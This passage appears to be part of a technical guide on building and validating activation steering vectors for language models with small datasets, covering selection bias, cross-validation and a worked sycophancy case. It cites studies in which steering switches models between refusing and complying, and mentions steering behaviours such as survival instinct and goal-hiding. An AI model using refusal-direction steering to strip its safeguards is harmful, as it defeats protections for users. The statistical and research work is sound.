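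HyperSteer in effect learns a prior, an expectation about which vector goes with which description. This is similar to shrinking an estimate toward a related behaviour's vector, except that the network supplies the target. Like any prior, it misleads when the new case differs from the cases it was learned from. The training concepts come from automatic labels for features inside Gemma models, and Sun, Baskaran and colleagues note that their scope and quality limit the method. They may include nothing similar to a model's habit of hiding its goals. The description may also be wrong or ambiguous. For example, "deception" could produce a vector that makes the model write about deception without affecting whether it deceives.

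A few real examples are more useful for checking such a vector than for building one. Suppose R = 20 and the noise spreads evenly over 100 directions. If a predicted vector has a cosine of 0.7 with μ, its average cosine with five real pair differences should be about 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.04. For a useless vector, the average would be about zero, so five pairs are usually enough to distinguish the two. The mean difference of five pairs would have a cosine of only 0.45 with μ.

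### Choosing which examples to use

A developer who has many candidate examples but little time to check them must choose which to use. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tried to choose the examples most likely to have been in the model's fine-tuning data, because they expected these to define the refusal direction best. They pooled seven safety datasets and ranked the examples with scores designed to detect training data. They then computed the mean difference between the 128 highest-ranked refusals and the 128 highest-ranked helpful answers.

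The table gives the share of prompts on which steering could switch the model between refusing and complying, averaged over both directions. A prompt counts if any tested steering strength worked.

| Examples used | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked 128 + 128, range over scores | 0.974–0.979 | 0.489–0.885 |
| Lowest-ranked 128 + 128, range over scores | 0.941–0.973 | 0.915–0.937 |
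| Random 128 + 128, average of ten draws | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Whole pool | 0.973 | 0.950 |

Random draws did almost as well as the whole pool in both models. In Tülu, whose fine-tuning data included much of the pool, careful selection beat the random average by at most 0.013. In Llama, whose fine-tuning data has no known overlap with the pool, every top-ranked selection did worse than the random draws, and the lowest-ranked examples did better than the highest-ranked.

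A random draw adds variance, but its expected mean difference is the same as the whole pool's. Selecting examples can change the expected difference, especially if the selection affects the two classes differently. In the worst selection, one dataset supplied 41 of the 128 refusals but 5 of the 128 helpful answers, so the vector also captured differences between datasets. Its cosine similarity with the whole pool's vector was 0.65, compared with 0.97 for random draws.

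The figure of 0.97 implies that the two classes' variances add up to about 7.5 times ‖μ‖². If each class contributes half, a rough estimate of the cosine from ten refusals and thousands of helpful answers is 0.85. The refusal direction is therefore easier to estimate than the direction in the first table of this section, where ten bad examples gave a cosine of only 0.58.

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of examples within the pool. With 128 examples of each kind from a single dataset, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 in Tülu and from 0.67 to 0.96 in Llama. The datasets from Tülu's fine-tuning mixture did better on average, but their advantage was only about 0.07 in Tülu, compared with 0.09 in Llama, so something other than Tülu's training on them must make them good for steering. When the candidates come from several sources, the safest approach is to draw at random within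 each source, taking the same number of examples for both classes.

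## Choosing layer, strength and complexity with a small validation set

After choosing the examples, the developer also uses data to decide where to add the vector and how strongly. A steering vector at d = 4,096 has 4,096 free parameters, but a developer who tries 22 layers, three token positions for reading the activations and five strengths is also choosing among 330 versions. Trying several ranks multiplies that number again. Parameter counts omit this search, so they understate how much freedom the intervention has to fit noise.

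The search is necessary because the choices matter. Hundia and colleagues steered Qwen3.5 9B toward a survival instinct, using vectors from three token positions. With activations averaged over the whole response, the best layer scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the unsteered 0.39. With activations from the last token of the prompt, the best layer scored 0.99.

### How much the best score overstates success

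Suppose a setting's true success rate is 80%. Its score on 64 prompts has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/64) = 0.05, or 5 points. Now suppose the developer tests 135 equally good settings and keeps the one with the highest score. (Robertson and colleagues search a grid of this size, 15 layers by nine strengths, after narrowing the layers.) The largest of 135 independent normal errors averages 2.61 standard errors, so the winner would score about 93%, 13 points too high. An exact binomial calculation gives 12 points, because no score can exceed 100%. The common shortcut σ√(2 ln K), for K settings with standard error σ, overestimates the excess at 16 points.

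In practice, the settings' errors are correlated, because the developer tests every setting on the same prompts. If the sample happens to contain easy prompts, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one setting beat another. If the errors of every pair of settings have correlation c, the expected overstatement is √(1 − c) times what it would be with independent errors. The table uses the normal approximation and a true success rate of 80%.

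| Settings tried | 64 prompts, independent errors | 64 prompts, correlation 0.8 | 256 prompts, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 15 | 8.7 points | 3.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 135 | 13.0 points | 5.8 points | 6.5 points |

Cutting the search from 135 settings to 15 removes only a third of the bias, while using four times as many prompts halves it.

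In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the effect of shared data in a search over ordinary prediction models. Selecting on the test set inflated accuracy by only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the shortcut predicts. According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), the bias builds up while several candidates are still close and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

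With small validation sets, the bias can still be as large as the gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic methods to improve the instructions given to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model. On mathematics problems, both methods raised the validation score by 6.0 points. One method made 20 comparisons on 50 problems and gained 0.4 points on new problems. The other compared three candidates on 100 problems and kept most of its gain on new problems.

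A simulation that also works for steering could have helped the researchers guess which gain to trust. They took the difference between the chosen candidate and the starting point on each validation problem, subtracted the average difference, and flipped the signs at random to imitate candidates with no real advantage. They recorded the best of k such imitations and repeated this 20,000 times. For the first method, the median best was 6.2 points, so its gain of 6.0 was about what noise alone would produce. For the second, 95% of the simulated values were below 4.9. The simulation treats the candidates as independent, so it is somewhat too strict when their settings are similar. It also can't detect every problem. For example, with another model, a validation gain of 15.6 points on a question-answering task became a loss of 3.2 points on the test set.

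A noisy search makes the reported score too high but usually does little harm to the intervention itself. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs for ordinary machine-learning models. In about 60% of the runs where tuning could help noticeably, the final setting was the best on new data of all those that had led during the search. In about 10%, it was worse on new data than the default or first setting. The developer should therefore always keep a sensible default in the final comparison.

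A larger validation set doesn't remove errors in the score itself. When Robertson and colleagues had three language models grade the same steered responses, all three models' grades favoured the same layer and strength for only 9 of 20 concepts.

### When no failures appear

Rare failures need a different calculation. If an intervention fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit,

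p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 clean prompts, the failure rate could still be almost 6%. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes 299 clean prompts, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to safety tests and notes that prompts from one template are not independent trials. If each template supplies m prompts whose outcomes have correlation c, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so 50 prompts give about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 11%. Substituting 26 for 50 in the rule is only approximate, so Kaur recommends modelling the clustering for the final figure. Either way, the limit applies only to prompts like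 those tested.

Showing that one intervention fails less often than another is harder still. By Kaur's calculation, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each intervention. A developer with 50 prompts can't tune the strength to minimise rare failures, because nearly all the settings will show zero failures.

### Keeping selection and testing apart

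The simplest remedy is a final test set that the developer uses once, after every choice is fixed. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) takes this approach, choosing each method's strength on separate calibration data and keeping it fixed for all later tests. Yang and colleagues instead chose strengths on their full evaluation set. They acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic, though they chose only one strength per method and averaged over hundreds of concepts.

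Some test questions can easily end up influencing the tuning. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tuned steering strengths for sycophancy on half of 300 questions and kept both answer orders of each question in the same half. But they repeated the split with different random seeds and combined the tuning results. They report that 12% to 15% of the test questions in each run had therefore influenced the strength through another run.

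With very few pairs, a separate test set is too small to be useful. Nested cross-validation gets a test result from every pair:

1. Set one template aside.
2. Using only the other templates, build the vectors and choose the layer, strength and rank by ordinary cross-validation.
3. Test the chosen intervention on the template set aside.
4. Repeat for every template and pool the test results.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this remedy on data with no real difference between the classes, so any apparent success had to be bias. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found nested estimates unbiased at every sample size tested, while ordinary cross-validation was still substantially biased with 1,000 examples. Most of that bias came from using all the data to select input features, rather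 than to tune parameters. By analogy, using the test pairs to build the vector is probably a worse mistake than using them to choose its strength.

As *BRIDGE* (2026) notes, the pooled score describes the whole procedure, not the specific intervention the developer deploys. The developer produces that intervention by running step 2 once more on all the pairs. If the chosen layer varies widely between folds, the pooled score is a poor guide to how the deployed intervention will perform.

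Error bars should be calculated using the same grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes variation in question difficulty. It also recommends using next-token probabilities where possible, because they are less noisy than right-or-wrong answers. Both suggestions suit steering, where the logit gap provides more information per prompt than a count of successes.

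### Searching fewer settings

A developer can use activations to rule out many settings before testing any behaviour. GRACE does this with the average cosine between pair differences. Hundia and colleagues used the discriminability index d′, which Braun had found to predict how well a dataset's vector steers. This index is the distance between the average positive and negative activations along the steering direction, divided by their typical standard deviation along that direction.

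The multiple-choice experiment covered five behaviours (sycophancy, survival instinct, short-sightedness, hallucination and corrigibility) and three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each pairing of behaviour and model, Hundia and colleagues built vectors from 300 examples and used 50 more for validation and 50 for testing. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs. They compared the full search with searches of only the one or three layers with the highest d′, choosing the strength on the validation set each time.

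The table gives the median share of the full search's improvement that the restricted searches kept. The open-ended tests used 32 prompts for validation and 32 for testing.

| Task and source of the activations | One layer, 5 runs | Three layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
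| Open-ended, last response token | 33% | 90% |

Searching three layers was therefore enough in most cases, but the medians don't show some large losses. For hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, the full search raised multiple-choice accuracy from 32% to 96%, while the three-layer search reached only 76%.

Small differences in these results mean little, because an accuracy of 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward sycophancy raised accuracy from 86% to 88% with the full search, a gain of one question, and lowered it to 82% with the restricted searches, a loss of two. The medians over 15 combinations are more reliable.

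In the open-ended tests, a language model graded each response. Very strong steering can produce nonsense that a grader wrongly scores as the target behaviour, such as hallucination. Before comparing scores, Hundia and colleagues therefore rejected any setting that produced more than three non-fluent responses out of 32.

Computing d′ from the same activations as the vector inflates it more with 40 pairs than with 300. Even if the two classes had the same mean, the estimated direction would separate the training texts by chance. With n pairs of independent texts that vary equally in k directions, d′ would then be about √(2k/n). For k = 100, that is 0.8 with 300 pairs but 2.2 with 40, which is within the range of 1.7 to 2.5 that Hundia and colleagues measured for their least separable behaviours. A developer with 40 pairs should therefore compute d′ on pairs that were not used to estimate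 the vector.

To shorten the search over strengths, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the largest strength that does not make the output degenerate, then searching only below it. Comparing candidates at a fixed side effect, as Sadeghi and Becker do in their experiments, saves more of the scarce behavioural prompts. Ordinary prompts are enough to set each candidate's strength, so behavioural prompts are needed only to choose between layers or kinds of intervention.

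### A worked case with 40 pairs

Suppose a model with d = 4,096 often accepts users' false statements, and a developer has 40 contrastive pairs in which one answer accepts a false statement and the other corrects it. The pairs come from eight templates with five different questions each. The measurements below are invented, but a developer would do the same calculations.

**Splitting the pairs.** The developer uses nested cross-validation, leaving out one template at a time, so each vector comes from 35 pairs and all 40 prompts provide a test result. Keeping two templates for a final test would leave only ten test prompts, and a success rate of 75% would have a standard error of 14 points. Inside each fold, the developer keeps the three layers with the highest held-out d′. Using eight folds and three layers is a judgement call. The results fairly test the whole procedure only if the templates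 resemble independent draws from the prompts the model will face, and the developer can't establish that from these 40 pairs.

**Estimating R.** At the best layer, two differences from different templates have an average cosine of 0.05, which gives an R of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Differences from the same template average 0.10, so template effects have a variance of 0.05 and the remaining noise 0.90, in units of the average squared length of a difference. The error of the mean difference is

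0.05/8 + 0.90/40 = 0.029,

compared with a squared signal of 0.05. The expected cosine with μ is therefore 1/√(1 + 0.029/0.05), or about 0.80. If leaving out one template at a time gives the average cosine a standard error of 0.008, the expected cosine could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.83.

The error formula is a theorem under the assumed split of the noise, while the cosine formula is an approximation. A low R would make a more complex intervention feasible, but it isn't enough reason to use one. If R were 2, the vector would already be accurate, and any remaining failures would more likely come from bias.

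To check the learning curve, the developer builds vectors from two, four and seven templates, scales them to equal length and measures how far each moves the logit gap on the template left out. The same error formula predicts cosines with μ of 0.55, 0.68 and 0.78. Suppose the gap moves by 1.1, 1.4 and 1.5. These effects are about twice the predicted cosines, as expected if sampling error is the main limit and the effect is proportional to the push along μ.

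That proportionality is an assumption, and three noisy points can't confirm it. If the curve had been flat, say 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and many prompts were still failing, the developer would have had a reason to try a more complex intervention after ruling out the other causes of a plateau.

**Testing a rank-1 map.** To avoid the cost of estimating a second push direction, the developer keeps the push along v̂ and lets only its size depend on the activation, using ridge regression to fit that dependence. Both interventions get strengths that cause the same change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. On the eight left-out templates, the map moves the logit gap further than the vector by

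0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.2.

The map's average advantage is 0.075 with a standard error of 0.088, so the developer keeps the vector. With eight templates, the average would have to be about 0.21 for a 95% interval to exclude zero. That interval assumes the differences are roughly normal, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations below a few hundred data points. Preferring the simpler intervention when the evidence is unclear is also a judgement. A consistent advantage across templates would justify the map. A rank-1 map with its own push direction would be worth testing only if this restricted map helped and the new direction also looked stable.

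The developer finds the strength at which the text starts to degenerate and tries five lower values at each of the three layers. Within the folds, the best of these 15 settings corrects the user on an average of 83% of prompts, compared with 75% (30 of 40) on the left-out templates. This 8-point drop is unsurprising. If all 15 settings had a true rate of 75%, choosing the best on 35 prompts would inflate its score by 13 points if the errors were independent and by 6 points if their correlation were 0.8.

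Without steering, the model corrected the user on 12 of the 40 prompts. Steering fixed 20 failures and caused two new ones, a net improvement of 45 percentage points. The standard error of this improvement is about 9 points if the prompts are independent and 11 if outcomes from the same template have a correlation of 0.1.

The developer should also try random vectors of the same length. In Kelkar and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3 32B, random vectors lowered the measure of sycophancy by 0.76 on average, and the vectors meant to lower it did better by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations of the random results. Suppose that in our example ten random vectors raise the success rate from 30% to only 34%. The direction then clearly matters. If they had raised it to 60%, most of the effect would have come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction, so a better estimate of μ or a higher rank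 would not have been the obvious next step.

For the final vector, the developer repeats the selection on all 40 pairs and chooses the lowest strength whose score is within one standard error of the best. This heuristic gives slightly lower apparent success but smaller side effects.

Tests for side effects need no contrastive pairs, so they can be much larger. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, steering turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 25 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.8, so the true loss could be from zero to about 3 points. If the developer can accept a loss of up to 2 points, this test is inconclusive. Using 4,000 questions would halve the standard error.

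None of the responses to 300 ordinary prompts is incoherent, which puts the upper limit on the rate of incoherent responses at 1%. The model also resists all 50 attempts to make it answer harmful requests, but its failure rate could still be as high as 6%. To exclude a rate above 1%, the developer needs 249 more independently designed attempts, and the model must resist all of them. The developer also has to decide how much damage is acceptable for the model's use, since the statistics can't determine this. If side effects appeared only on prompts that needed no correction, that would favour a gate, provided that a detector could reliably separate those prompts.

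**Deciding whether to collect more pairs.** The learning curve is still rising and the map shows no clear advantage, so collecting more pairs is a better choice than adding parameters. Raising the expected cosine from 0.80 to 0.90 would take 60 more pairs if each new template supplied five, or about 50 if every new pair had its own template. At the same length, the vector would then push 13% further along μ and 28% less in other directions. Pushing less in other directions might resolve the doubt about general knowledge, but only if that push causes the loss.

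The new pairs would also make the next evaluation more precise. With many more templates, the developer could test the rank-1 map again. This would be worth doing if the success rate stopped rising before it was high enough and separate vectors for different contexts did better on left-out templates. If the developer can't get new templates, the 40-pair vector is usable where a 75% success rate is good enough, provided it passes the side-effect tests.
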